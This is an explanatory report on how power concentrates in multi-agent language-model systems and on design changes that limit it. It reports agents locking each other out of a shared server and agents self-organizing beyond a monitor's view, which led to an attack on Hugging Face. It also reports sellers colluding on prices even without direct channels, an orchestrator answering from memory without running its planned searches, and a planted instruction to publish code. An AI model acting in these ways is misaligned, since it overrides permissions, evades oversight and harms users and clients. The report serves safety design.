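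*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing et al., 2026) avoids this problem by identifying which groups of participants can bring about an outcome. The paper lists 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a file of passwords, and checks 13 configurations of three coding tools. For each outcome, a participant scores 1 if it can act alone, ½ if it needs one other participant, ⅓ if it needs two, and 0 if it can't contribute. The participant's overall score is the average of these scores.

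When Codex has to ask the user for approval, the main agent can bring about 318 of the outcomes alone and 279 with the user, so it scores (318 + 279/2) / 599 = 0.764. In full-access mode, it can bring about all 599 alone and scores 1. The number of possible outcomes rises only from 597 to 599, but the share that the agent can bring about alone rises from 53 to 100 percent.

The main agent's score stays the same when it creates subagents. Each subagent that Codex creates with inherited rights also scores 0.764 or 1. With nine such subagents, the Herfindahl index for rights would fall to 0.1, as if authority were widely spread. The main agent's score did fall when it needed another participant's agreement. In the most permissive mode of Google's Gemini CLI, adding an AI reviewer cut the score from 0.916 to 0.468.

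Chen and colleagues' measure weights all outcomes equally, so reading a password file counts no more than a trivial edit. It also scores a careless reviewer the same as a careful one, and people who review permission requests in coding tools approve most of them. Neither measure accounts for the right to revoke, so before the lockouts, both would have rated the three agents on Anthropic's shared server as equals.

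## How hubs arise without being designed

The three agents on Anthropic's shared server started as equals and became unequal when one of them locked the others out. A network can also become unequal without a lockout or an appointed leader, if agents that already have many links attract still more links. A system designed without a hub may therefore still develop one.

### Preferential attachment, step by step

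Suppose agents join a network one at a time, and each newcomer links to one existing agent. The more links an agent has, the more likely the newcomer is to pick it:

chance of picking agent i = links of i / sum of all agents' links

Start with two linked agents, A and B.

1. C joins. A and B have one link each, so the choice is a coin toss. Say C picks A.
2. D joins. A now has two links, and B and C have one each, so D picks A with a probability of 2/4. Say it does.
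3. E joins. A has three links and the others have one each, so E picks A with a probability of 3/6.

Five agents therefore form a star in a quarter of cases (1/2 × 1/2). If each newcomer picked an agent at random, that would fall to one in twelve (1/3 × 1/4).

C's coin toss has a lasting effect, even though A isn't better than B at anything in this example. If the network grows to 100 agents after C has picked A, A ends up with 15 links on average and B with 7.5, so A still has twice as many. If each new agent picked at random instead, A would average 5.7 links and B 4.7, the same one-link lead A had after C's pick.

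Network scientists call this process preferential attachment, a name that comes from a 1999 paper by Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert. In 1968, the sociologist Robert Merton had described a similar pattern in scientists' careers, in which early recognition brings more recognition.

### How language models choose partners

Language models also tend to choose partners that are already popular. Papachristou and Yuan (2024), in *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs*, grew networks of 200 nodes by adding one node at a time. For each new node, a model saw the existing links and picked a node to connect to. Every model picked well-connected nodes more often than it would have by chance. The preference was weakest in GPT-3.5 and stronger in the more capable models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Lowering GPT-3.5's temperature, which makes its output less random, also strengthened the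 preference.

Papachristou and Yuan also estimated how unequal the finished networks were by fitting a curve on which the share of nodes with d links falls as d^(−γ). A larger γ normally means fewer very large hubs. The results are hard to interpret because they read a larger γ as a sign of more hubs when comparing models, but of fewer hubs when comparing social settings.

In other tests, the models preferred partners who shared contacts with them and partners who resembled them, even if only in their favourite colour. A preference for shared contacts can weaken a hub, because if two agents who both know the hub link directly, the hub is no longer the only route between them. The balance between these preferences depended on the network. In a Facebook friendship network, models gave more weight to shared contacts and similarity than to popularity. In a company network, models playing employees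 often linked to managers.

These models date from 2024 or earlier and had no task that a good partner could help with. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (Zhang and Krishnamurthy, July 2026) gives agents a reason to choose partners well, because each agent has one of five pieces of evidence about a question and needs to get the rest from others.

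A network starts with four unlinked agents, two each of two types, and grows over 100 steps. In each step, the software picks pairs of agents. One agent writes a paragraph to persuade the other to work with it, and the other accepts or refuses. An agent that accepts also decides how many tokens, how many extra rounds of conversation and how much reasoning effort to devote to the link. A new agent joins in about half of the steps, so a run with the default settings ends with roughly 54 agents.

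Part of the preferential attachment is built into this design, because the software picks the more prominent type more often. If a type makes up half of the agents but has 70 percent of the communication, the software picks it about 66 percent of the time. This rule treats both types alike at the start, so it can't explain why the same type tends to get ahead. That initial lead must come from how the models write and respond to proposals, and the rule then makes it larger.

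Zhang and Krishnamurthy measure a type's influence as the communication it sends divided by the communication it receives. A "central" agent in their results is therefore one that others listen to more than it listens to them, which isn't quite the same as having many links.

| Difference between the two types | Type that usually had more influence |
|---|---|
| Model size or version, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | The stronger model |
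| Closed and open models, such as Grok and Mistral | The closed model |
| Role, with the same model for both | Explainers over verifiers, proponents over opponents, comprehensive analysts over selective ones |
| Role, with the stronger model in the less influential role | The same roles as above, despite their weaker model |

The gaps lasted until the end of the runs. Zhang and Krishnamurthy also prove that each type's share of the communication settles at one stable level if the feedback isn't too strong. Early luck had a permanent effect in the example of A and B, but here the final gap depends on how models respond to each type, so a developer could in principle predict it.

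The stronger models' lead may partly reflect their reputation, because every proposal named the sender's model. In experiments by Mao and colleagues, such labels affected which subagents an orchestrator trusted.

In the last row of the table, agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had more influence than agents running on the much newer Gemini 3.5 Flash. This is partly due to their roles, since an explainer sends information and a verifier checks what it receives. The debates are more informative because an opponent has as much to say as a proponent, and they suggest that models listen more to agents that argue for an answer than to agents that object to it.

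To see how this affects answers, Zhang and Krishnamurthy froze the finished networks and ran them for five more rounds on 50 questions. When the influential agents were the more reliable type, correct answers became more common from round to round, and weakening the links from them to the other type reduced accuracy. When the influential agents were the less reliable type, false claims became more common, and weakening those links improved accuracy modestly.

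All agents in these last tests ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the tests compare more and less reliable agents rather than stronger and weaker models. They don't directly show how much harm a weak model does at the centre. Han and colleagues' older comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 hubs is still better evidence for that.

### A coordinator that nobody appointed

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant each to work alone. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents began using a shared channel, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. The incident is best known for the attack on the company Hugging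 Face that grew out of it, but it also left a rare record of a large agent network that nobody designed.

One agent became a main coordinator. It noticed that many agents were duplicating each other's work and sent out hundreds of assignments. On 9 July it sent about 20 percent of all assignments on the channel. Its share was about 5 percent by 11 July and averaged about 10 percent over all its active periods. METR describes these figures as uncertain because they combine two ways of classifying messages.

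The agents that received assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received work that traced back to the coordinator. With a sample this small, the true share could be from about a sixth to about half. Even so, a count of the coordinator's own messages would probably understate its reach, as in Bonacich's example of a chain of command.

Preferential attachment explains only part of this. In its simple form, it favours the earliest agents, but this coordinator joined about ten hours after another agent had opened the channel, when dozens were already active. Its head start came from the channel's founder, which was working on the same task and shared its research with the coordinator. The coordinator then became the founder's designated successor.

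The coordinator's share fell partly because it became less active and partly because others took on the same role. Redwood Research's web edition of the *Brief independent investigation* (2026) describes several agents that, in the later phase, assigned others to different parts of the work. No agent alone controlled who could give assignments. Agents also developed conventions for claiming a shared resource, asking others to wait and vetoing a plan, although these didn't always work.

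The designed topology therefore did not show how the agents were actually connected. A monitor that relied on it would have shown 1,200 separate agents while hundreds of them were working on joint projects. Coordination became concentrated within a day, then spread out again over the next two days.

This case is weak evidence about how long such positions last. The agents largely shared a goal, so they had little reason to compete for the coordinator's role. Sending an assignment also doesn't prove that anyone carried it out. The most important coordinators stopped running early on 12 July, along with many other agents, for reasons that METR couldn't determine. It is therefore unknown whether the network's later coordinators would have kept their positions.

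### A chief executive in name

Anthropic tried appointing a leader in another of its August 2026 experiments. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game, using a forum and a shared code repository. In one version of the prompt, Anthropic told the agents to form teams and work together. In a second, it prescribed the types of team, such as programmers and play testers. In a third, it named one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from that agent.

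The choice of prompt made little difference, and the games were bad in every version. The choice of model had a much larger effect on how the agents worked. In groups of 80, agents running on Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes to the shared code, but few of these became part of the game. Agents running on the newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly by not editing each other's files.

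Emerson's definition may explain why the title matters so little. A chief executive has power only if the others depend on it, and agents that keep to their own files need very little from anyone. The agents in the July incident, in contrast, wanted information that only other agents could provide. This explanation is a guess. Anthropic averaged its coordination figures over the three prompts, so they don't show whether agents followed the chief executive's assignments.

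The same experiments point to a faster way for a hub to form. In an early version of the game task, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same moment gave their part of the code the same name. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation. If 30 copies had to pick a coordinator from a list, most might pick the same one without any gradual build-up of links.

### When others can link around a hub

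A hub's advantage may not last if other agents can change their links. The laboratory experiments on exclusion kept the network fixed, but sociologists have also studied what would happen if the weaker parties could look for new partners.

In *The Evolution of Exchange Networks*, Bonacich simulated exchange on a grid where each party could deal only with parties on the eight squares around it. A party that averaged less than 5 of 24 points over four rounds moved to a random neighbouring square, if that square was free. One simulation began with a star in which four outer parties competed for one hub. The outer parties drifted away, and the network ended up as a pair and a triangle. One party in the triangle missed out each round, but not always the same one, so average earnings became roughly equal.

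The result is different if the parties form two groups, such as buyers and sellers, and can deal only with the other group. When the groups are the same size, everyone ends up in a pair. When one group is larger, its members stay weak however often they switch partners, because there are too few partners for all of them. Orchestrators and subagents are two such groups if subagents can't do business with each other. If there are more subagents than orchestrators have slots for, a single subagent may gain by switching orchestrators, but subagents as a group will not.

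Unlike Bonacich's parties, which move blindly, the parties in *The Stability of Exchange Networks* (Doğan, van Assen and colleagues, 2007) choose their links to increase their own earnings. Each party pays for every link it has. Two parties add a link if at least one of them gains and neither loses, and either can drop a link alone. A network is stable if no such change is worth making.

Doğan and colleagues used expected value theory to predict earnings in all 13,597 networks with two to eight members. Only 180 of these networks are stable at any link cost, and in none of them does one party take almost everything. The best-placed party in any stable network gets 14.7 of 24 points before link costs. Unequal networks like that one are also fragile, since a small change in the cost of a link is enough to make them unstable. These are the results for four parties:

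| Network | Cost per link, for each party, at which it is stable | Average earnings before link costs |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone linked to everyone | 0 to 4.0 | 12 each |
| Ring | 2.8 to 5.1 | 12 each |
| Two separate pairs | 3.5 to 12 | 12 each |
| Triangle, with the fourth party left out | 4.1 to 6.6 | 8 each in the triangle, 0 for the fourth |
| Line | Never | 15.5 for inner parties, 6.9 for outer ones |

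The often-studied line of four is unstable whatever a link costs. The outer parties would each gain 5.1 points by linking to each other, so they do it if a link costs less than that. The inner parties each gain 3.5 points from the link between them, so they drop it if it costs more than that. Either change removes the inner parties' advantage.

An equal network can still leave everyone with fewer points, though. If each link costs both parties 3 points, the ring is stable and leaves each party with 12 − 6 = 6 points, while two separate pairs would leave each with 9. The pairs wouldn't last, because a party from one pair would link with a party from the other to gain the advantage of an inner position, and the remaining two would then link too. Everyone ends up spending points on links whose only purpose is to improve their bargaining position.

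These predictions assume that parties know the whole network and consider only one change at a time. Doğan and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested how exchange networks evolve.

A hub that profits from connecting others is harder to remove. In the 2005 version of their paper, Goyal and Vega-Redondo found that parties who choose their links strategically end up in a star, with one party as the intermediary for everyone else. In the earlier example with ten outer nodes, two outer nodes that link directly each get 1/2 from their joint gain, instead of 1/3 when the hub takes a share. They won't form the link if it costs each of them more than 1/6.

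An outer node could become a second hub by linking to the other nine outer nodes. No node would then be critical, and every outer node would earn 5 instead of 3.5, before paying for the new links. But the new hub would pay for nine links to gain 1.5, while the others would each pay for one link to gain the same amount. If a link costs 0.5, the new hub loses 3 and each of the others gains 1. The outer nodes would be better off as a group, but none of them has a reason to become the second hub unless the others share the cost.

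The two kinds of hub differ in how much the other parties gain from a new link. A party left out of an exchange gets nothing, so one new link can bring it a whole deal. An outer node in a star of routes can already reach everyone, so a new link only saves it a fee. An orchestrator that gets good terms by making suppliers compete may therefore lose its advantage once they are free to find other customers. An orchestrator that connects agents with no other contact could keep its position for much longer, even where those agents are free to link.

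Neither kind of change is possible if the agents can't add links. In a coding tool, the product largely determines which links exist, and training can also fix which model acts as orchestrator. On the shared channel in July, by contrast, any agent could reach any other by posting a message. A second coordinator could therefore start with little effort and without anyone's permission, which may be why the first one's share fell so quickly.

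## Design changes that weaken a hub, and what they cost

Most products don't let agents set up a second coordinator, so an orchestrator usually loses power only if a designer changes the system.

Emerson worked out which changes are possible in principle. Either party's wants can change, and so can its alternatives, which gives four ways to balance a relation in which subagent B needs orchestrator A more than A needs B:

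- **Withdrawal.** B comes to care less about what A provides.
- **New partners.** B finds other sources for it.
- **Status.** A comes to care more about what B provides, often because B's side offers prestige, which costs little to give.
- **Coalition.** B joins forces with A's other partners, so A can't play them off against each other.

A designer can add links to give subagents new partners, and approval rules to let them act as a coalition. Withdrawal and status depend on motives, which a subagent in a coding tool may not have. The nearest equivalents might be to let a subagent hand back a task without being scored lower, and to base part of the orchestrator's score on how subagents rate its instructions. It is unclear whether either would work.

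People often adapt to a stronger party by changing their values until giving in hurts less. Emerson called this cost reduction and distinguished it from balancing, which it can resemble, because it leaves the weaker party just as exposed to the next demand. Similarly, training a subagent to accept every instruction removes friction without reducing the orchestrator's power.

A new link between two weak parties isn't a coalition either. In Emerson's example, children B and C both know A but not each other. If B and C become friends, each gains another playmate, but they don't act together against A. Emerson expected this to balance the network completely. If B and C each found a separate new friend instead, he expected only some of the relations to balance. This second change creates a five-person line with A in the centre, and later experiments suggest that it can reverse the advantage, making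 B and C strong and A weak.

Here are the main changes available to a designer:

| Change | Power it weakens | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second orchestrator or route | Control of the only route | Calculations, experiments with people | Duplicate work, conflicting orders |
| Lateral links | Exclusion, control of routes | Experiments with people and with agents | Errors spread more easily, collusion |
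| Other customers for each subagent | Exclusion | Calculations | A subagent may be busy when needed |
| Channel from subagents to the user | Control of information | Indirect | The user's time |
| Votes over results | Sway over the answer | Small tests with agents | Several times the computing |
| Independent checker | Final say over the result | Used in an experiment, but not compared with having none | Delay, and possibly a new hub |
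| Rights that shrink when passed on | Authority to act | Proved, and tested for speed | Setup, blocked work |
| Depth limits, several approvals | Authority to act | Mostly proposals | Delay |
| Caps on any agent's share | Control of budgets and markets | A proposal | Easy to evade |

### A second orchestrator

A second orchestrator linked to the same subagents lets them and the user bypass the first. In the earlier example with ten outer nodes, adding one cut the first hub's earnings from 20 to 5.5, provided the routes compete. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, intermediaries also took much less of the gain when traders could bypass them. Both results are about prices, so they apply best to orchestrators that sell their services.

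In a coding tool, a second orchestrator would give the subagents' reports a second reading, which helps only if the two orchestrators make different mistakes. Copies of one model often make the same ones. In one of its August 2026 experiments, Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive. More than half chose to build a ray tracer (a program that renders images by following rays of light) or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures. Two orchestrators should therefore run on different models, or at least start from different information.

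In Kim and colleagues' tests, an orchestrator and its team used 3.85 times as many tokens as a single agent, so two complete teams would use about 7.7 times as many. Sharing the subagents would use fewer tokens, but then B might get contradictory instructions from the two orchestrators. If B follows one of them and the client loses money, it's unclear which orchestrator's firm should be held responsible.

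Removing central control can also waste shared resources. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that requested a turn 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. An orchestrator, or even a simple queue, would have prevented this. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules, but thinks its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how cooperative the model is.

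### Lateral links

Direct links between subagents weaken a hub by giving the subagents a route around it. In an exchange network, these links can also give subagents another partner, which is how one such link cut the orchestrator's share from 1 to 3/4. Anthropic already supports direct links through its agent teams and through messaging between separate Claude Code sessions.

Agents with lateral links can do good work without an orchestrator if the parts of the job don't depend on each other. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum, identical instructions and 15 open-source projects to search for security flaws. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which ones were valid and new. With the model Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working alone on assigned sections of code found 21 using 6.5 million.

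The group found about 10 flaws per million tokens, and the solo agents found about 3. This overstates the group's advantage, because the solo agents were told to look in the core code and roughly half of the group's findings were outside it. Within the core code, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so using both methods would find more than either alone. The experiment didn't test a version with an orchestrator, so it doesn't show whether a star would have done better.

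Agents that depend on each other's work may still hardly use the links they have. When Anthropic had five models build the fantasy game described earlier, only Sonnet 5's agents both worked on shared files and got most of their changes accepted.

More links also let a faulty subagent affect more of the others. Isolation makes subagents dependent on the orchestrator, but it also protects them from each other. In Abedini and colleagues' experiment, a faulty agent did more damage in a mesh than at the edge of a star.

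### Collusion

Subagents that can talk to each other can also agree on prices. Anthropic tested this with three to eight agents selling in the same market, each with the same wholesale cost and instructions to maximize its own profit. In the textbook version of this game, buyers go to the cheapest seller, so the sellers undercut each other until the price is barely above cost.

With a private channel, the agents began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent argued that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

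Subagents can weaken a hub by forming a coalition, as Emerson described. Suppose that three subagents compete for an orchestrator's two slots and each deal is worth 1. According to the theory, the orchestrator keeps the full 2. If the subagents agree never to work for less than 1/2, the orchestrator keeps 1 and the subagents share the other 1, perhaps by taking turns to sit out. If the orchestrator is buying on behalf of a client, the client probably bears this loss, so a more equal division among agents isn't necessarily better for people.

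Cutting the lateral links between subagents may not do much to prevent collusion. Anthropic removed all direct channels, and the agents still colluded by matching each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board. A designer who wants subagents to compete would probably have to hide their bids from each other too. Hiding bids makes prices harder for outsiders to check, unless an auditor can see them.

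### Other customers, and a line to the user

The word "fallback" can refer to two opposite changes. Adding a replacement for a subagent protects the job if that subagent fails, but it also strengthens the orchestrator, which needs only one spare to get the whole gain. Giving the subagent another customer weakens the orchestrator.

In the earlier example, the job was worth $100, and the orchestrator could earn $40 elsewhere and the subagent nothing, so they split it $70 to $30. If the subagent could earn $20 elsewhere, the surplus would shrink to $40. Each would get half of that on top of what it could earn elsewhere, so the subagent would get $40 and the orchestrator $60. Outside work also limits how far subagents undercut each other. If every subagent can earn 0.3 elsewhere, an idle one won't accept less than that for a deal worth 1, and the orchestrator gets at most 0.7.

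These calculations assume that agents use their alternatives, and most of the small models in Shah and colleagues' experiment didn't. A subagent with several customers may also be busy when the orchestrator needs it.

In a coding tool, subagents work only for the orchestrator, but a designer can still make them less dependent on it for information by giving each one the user's request in its original wording. In Xu and colleagues' tests, most of the user's limits that went missing were lost when the orchestrator restated the request, so this change would address the step where most of the losses occurred. It uses slightly more tokens and gives a compromised subagent more information about the job.

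A two-way channel between the user and subagents would go further. Claude Code lets the user write to a running subagent but doesn't give subagents the tool for asking the user questions. Some evidence suggests models would use such a channel well. When Anthropic's three agents made peace on their shared server, they often wrote down what the conflict was about and asked for a human to intervene.

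The user's attention is the main limit. People already approve most permission requests in coding tools, and more questions could make them less careful. The user might also give a subagent an answer that contradicts the orchestrator's plan, so the software should send the orchestrator a copy of the answer.

### Votes over results

An orchestrator often relies on a single unchecked result. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in 78 of 147 annotated logs (53.1 percent) of agents working on research questions and software problems.

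The figure includes logs from a system with only one agent. In Bappy and colleagues' example, the orchestrator planned four searches and then answered from memory without running any of them, so it had no subagent's result to accept. The count therefore measures how often nobody checked an important claim, but not how often a second subagent would have caught an error.

A vote is one way to add a check. If three agents are each right 80 percent of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). This takes three times the work, and if all three make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 80 percent of the time.

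Engineers have studied voting among unreliable computers for decades under the name Byzantine fault tolerance. A Byzantine fault is one where a computer may do anything, including send different false messages to different partners. In the classical result, a group can still reach a correct agreement if fewer than a third of its members are faulty, so four computers can tolerate one faulty member and seven can tolerate two.

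*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adapted this idea to language models. Seven agents answer a question, each with a confidence score. Depending on the version of the method, the score is the agent's own stated confidence or a small classifier's estimate based on the model's internal activity. An agent switches to a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. A fixed rule then chooses the answer whose supporters are most confident on average.

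In each test, one agent ran on a stronger model and six ran on a weaker one. Zheng and colleagues count those six as faulty. The table shows the percentage of agents that were correct before and after they compared answers.

| Topology | Maths, stated confidence | Safety questions, stated confidence | Both tasks, internal estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mesh | 70 → 90 | 26 → 30 | 14 → 100 |
| Star, strong model at the hub | 61 → 100 | 21 → 43 | 14 → 100 |
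| Chain | 70 → 81 | 31 → 31 | 14 → 43 |
| Star, weak model at the hub | 67 → 69 | 17 → 4 | 14 → 29 |

The last column depends on how many neighbours the strong agent has. At the start, only the strong agent is right, or one agent in seven (14 percent). Its neighbours then copy it. If it is the hub of a star, it has six neighbours, so all seven agents end up right. If it is at the edge, its only neighbour is the hub, so two of the seven (29 percent) end up right.

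When the rule used the internal estimate, the group's final choice was correct on every question in all of these topologies. A weak hub could keep the right answer from reaching most of the other agents, but it couldn't stop the rule from counting that answer. Much of the protection therefore depends on who counts the votes. If an orchestrator collects them and writes up the result, voting may do little to limit the orchestrator's influence.

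The results depend on a good measure of confidence. When agents stated their own confidence on the safety questions, the group chose correctly only 20 to 40 percent of the time, whatever the topology. Estimating confidence from a model's inner workings requires access that customers of closed models usually don't have.

Other features of the test also make it easier than real use. Each task had only ten questions, chosen so that the strong model would do well and the weak one badly. The faulty agents weren't trying to deceive anyone, whereas an attacker would claim to be completely confident. In the maths test where agents stated their confidence, most were already right before comparing answers, although six of the seven counted as faulty. So the experiment doesn't show that language models can withstand six real attackers out of seven. Zheng and colleagues also note that repeated exchanges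 take a lot of computing power.

Voting suits work that several agents can each do in full, such as judging the same document, better than work divided among them. If only B has read the filings, the other agents can outvote B without being able to correct its mistakes. Anthropic's groups often voted against the option favoured by facts that only one member knew.

### A checker that the orchestrator doesn't control

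A designer can give the final decision to a separate checker instead of counting votes. The orchestrator shouldn't choose that checker, since Mao and colleagues found that orchestrators favour subagents from their own model family. It also shouldn't write the checker's instructions, because it could leave out the same limit it had forgotten.

Anthropic used such an arbiter in its search for security flaws, but didn't run the same search without it, so the arbiter's contribution is unknown. A software flaw is also easier to confirm than a summary of company filings.

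Suppose an orchestrator's final answer contains a serious mistake 16 percent of the time, as in the earlier calculation with five subagents. A checker that catches half of these mistakes lowers the figure to 8 percent. If it also wrongly rejects one in ten good answers, 8.4 percent of all jobs are sent back unnecessarily. Checking delays every job, and every answer must now pass through the checker to reach the user. Limiting the checker to approving or rejecting answers, without rewriting them, would keep it from becoming a second orchestrator.

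*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, March 2026) proposes a whole system built around this separation. Ruan objects that current agents plan, carry out and judge their own work. The proposal divides these powers among three branches. One sets the rules and limits of a job, another does the work within them, and a third checks the result before anyone releases it or takes an irreversible step. Software would enforce agents' duties and permissions through contracts on a blockchain, a shared record that no single participant can quietly alter.

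In the financial analysis, the client's firm would set the limits, A and its subagents would do the work, and an agent outside A's control would decide whether E may send the report. This would protect against an orchestrator that forgets or ignores a limit. It wouldn't help if that agent ran on the same model as A and overlooked the same error.

Ruan illustrates the design with a cross-border payment but reports no experiment testing the design. The full plan has more than sixty governing institutions, which seems far too many for a five-agent team. Ruan's foundation also has an interest in the design being adopted, because the system would run on its own token. But a firm could enforce the basic separation with ordinary permissions instead of a blockchain.

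### Limits on authority

Rights that shrink with each delegation limit what a subagent can do, but they leave the orchestrator holding everything it might need to pass on. *Overlaying Governance*, the June 2026 framework from Huawei, offers a partial way out. Under its rules, an agent can use a resource only if all of these conditions hold:

1. A person has permission to use it.
2. An unbroken chain of delegations leads from that person to the agent.
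3. The agent has an active session in the part of the organization that the resource belongs to.

The chain can bypass the orchestrator. The client's firm could give B access to the filings directly, so A would never need access.

Ibrahim and Li proved that their framework gives no agent access unless it meets the conditions. If the firm cancels a delegation or it expires, every agent whose access depended on it loses that access. In their example, an agent reads a design document containing a hidden instruction to publish the project's code. The agent might try to follow the instruction, but it has only the right to read, so the attempt fails. The protection works only if every action goes through the permission check, and it doesn't stop an agent from misusing a right it properly holds.

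Ibrahim and Li also measured the delay in simulated offices with up to 786,000 recorded relations. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds in the largest office. Adding the agents' permissions raised the median by at most 32 percent, but the average more than doubled in the largest cases, which means a few checks were much slower. The delay is negligible compared with the time a language model takes to answer. The main drawbacks are the work of deciding who needs what and the jobs that stall when someone decides wrongly.

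The framework also describes approval by several parties and limits on delegation depth, but its speed tests included neither. With a depth limit of zero, an agent can't delegate at all, and with a limit of one, its subagents can't delegate further. Xu and colleagues' results give some indirect support for low limits. Deeper supervisor trees overstepped far more often than shallow ones but completed slightly more of the work, so a limit would have slightly reduced the work completed.

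Requiring approval from several parties is closer to Emerson's view of authority. A dean can make a lecturer hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty supports the demand. If the dean ordered the lecturer to polish the dean's car, the faculty would side with the lecturer. An orchestrator that needs other parties' consent for risky actions is in a similar position.

The number of approvals matters a lot. Suppose that each reviewer makes the wrong decision 10 percent of the time, independently of the others:

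| Rule | Bad action approved | Good action blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 10% |
| Two of three must approve | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three must approve | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Requiring two of three reviewers to agree reduces both kinds of error but takes up to three reviews. Using three copies of one model would help much less, because their mistakes wouldn't be independent.

Caps limit an agent's share of a budget or market instead of its individual actions. Ruan proposes a progressive tax to keep any agent from becoming a monopoly. This would address Tomašev and colleagues' worry that one orchestrator could outcompete the rest, but it's only a proposal, and a firm could evade it by splitting one agent into ten. A cap would therefore have to count everything under the same owner. Caps make the most sense for money. Rights can be copied, so a cap on shares would reward an orchestrator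 for handing out copies even if it kept every right itself.

### Using fewer agents

All these changes add agents, links or checks. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) instead suggests that in many cases companies consider folding subagents back into the main agent. That agent then loads specialized instructions, called skills, only when it needs them.

According to Anthropic, companies tend to give each department its own subagent, so the system copies the organization chart. One company had about a dozen specialists behind a single customer service agent, but it struggled to keep their style consistent, and the handovers made customers wait. In comparisons at several companies, a single agent with skills frequently gave better results than a team of subagents or one huge set of instructions, and it often cost less and responded faster.

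Cornelißen (2026), in *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab*, a German news report on the article, adds that one customer measured roughly twice the speed of its earlier multi-agent system. The report also lists typical problems of large teams: details are lost at each handover, departments build overlapping subagents, and each department tests its own part while nobody measures the overall result.

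Anthropic doesn't name the customers, so outsiders can't check these comparisons, but the advice fits Kim and colleagues' finding that extra agents tend to hurt performance once a single agent does reasonably well. Anthropic still recommends subagents when an agent's context gets so full that its performance drops, when tasks can run in parallel, or when one agent struggles with too many tools or conflicting instructions. It also values them for checking work and keeping permissions separate.

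Folding removes the relation instead of balancing it, so it isn't one of Emerson's balancing operations. No subagent depends on the hub any more, and facts can't get lost in handovers. But one agent now holds all the information, budget and rights. If it reads a planted document, it can act on it without having to persuade another agent. Folding therefore makes most sense for jobs where mistakes are easy to correct, or where permissions set outside the agent already limit the damage.

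### A worked redesign

A designer could compare such changes using the example of the financial analysis team. As before, B searches the database, C works with the files, D runs code and E emails the report. Orchestrator A has given each of them $10 and one right. A keeps $60 and can use all five rights, including the right to create subagents.

Four subagents make six pairs: BC, BD, BE, CD, CE and DE. Every link goes to A, so all six pairs depend on it.

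The next step is to remove each agent in turn and see whether the others can still finish. Removing an agent means stopping it and cancelling its authority, as the firm might do after an attack.

- **Without A,** the subagents can't reach each other. They also lose their rights, which came through A. The job stops.
- **Without B,** A can search the database itself or create a replacement. The same goes for C, D and E.

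If three lateral links are added in the order of the work (B–C, C–D and D–E), no pair of subagents depends on A. One link would have left five dependent pairs, and two links in a row would have left three. The job still stops if the firm removes A, because the subagents can pass work along but lack the rights needed to do it.

In the second change, the firm gives each specialist its right and its $10 directly. A keeps $60 and the right to create subagents. A's share of the money stays the same, but the earlier concentration index falls from 0.40 to 0.21 because it averages each agent's shares of the five rights and the budget.

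| | Original star | With lateral links | With lateral links and direct rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent pairs that depend on A | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Rights A can use alone | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Money A controls | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| Remove A | Job stops | Job stops | The others can finish |
| Remove B, C or D | A takes over | A takes over | Job stops |
| Remove E | A takes over | A takes over | A gives the client the report |

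With both changes, the subagents can finish without A if they already have their instructions and $10 each is enough. They can't create new subagents or use A's $60. But if B fails, no other agent can open the database. A can create a new search agent but can't give it database access, because A doesn't have that access itself, so the job waits until the firm grants access again.

The redesign has replaced one indispensable agent with three. If all five agents are equally likely to break down, one in five breakdowns stops the job in the original team, compared with three in five after both changes. But a hijacked orchestrator could use all five rights before the redesign and only one after it. A firm might therefore prefer the original if it worries mainly about breakdowns, or the redesign if it worries more about attacks.

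The test also misses harm from an agent that keeps running. A still writes the first instructions for all four subagents, so it can leave out a limit the client set. Giving the subagents the client's original request would address that more directly than either change.

The new design needs a second holder for each critical right if it is to survive the loss of any one agent. C could stand in for B, D for C, and B for D. But then a hijacked B could run code as well as search the database. Conditional delegation, which *Overlaying Governance* supports, could keep each standby right inactive until the firm confirms that the usual holder has failed. The job would then wait for that confirmation whenever an agent failed.
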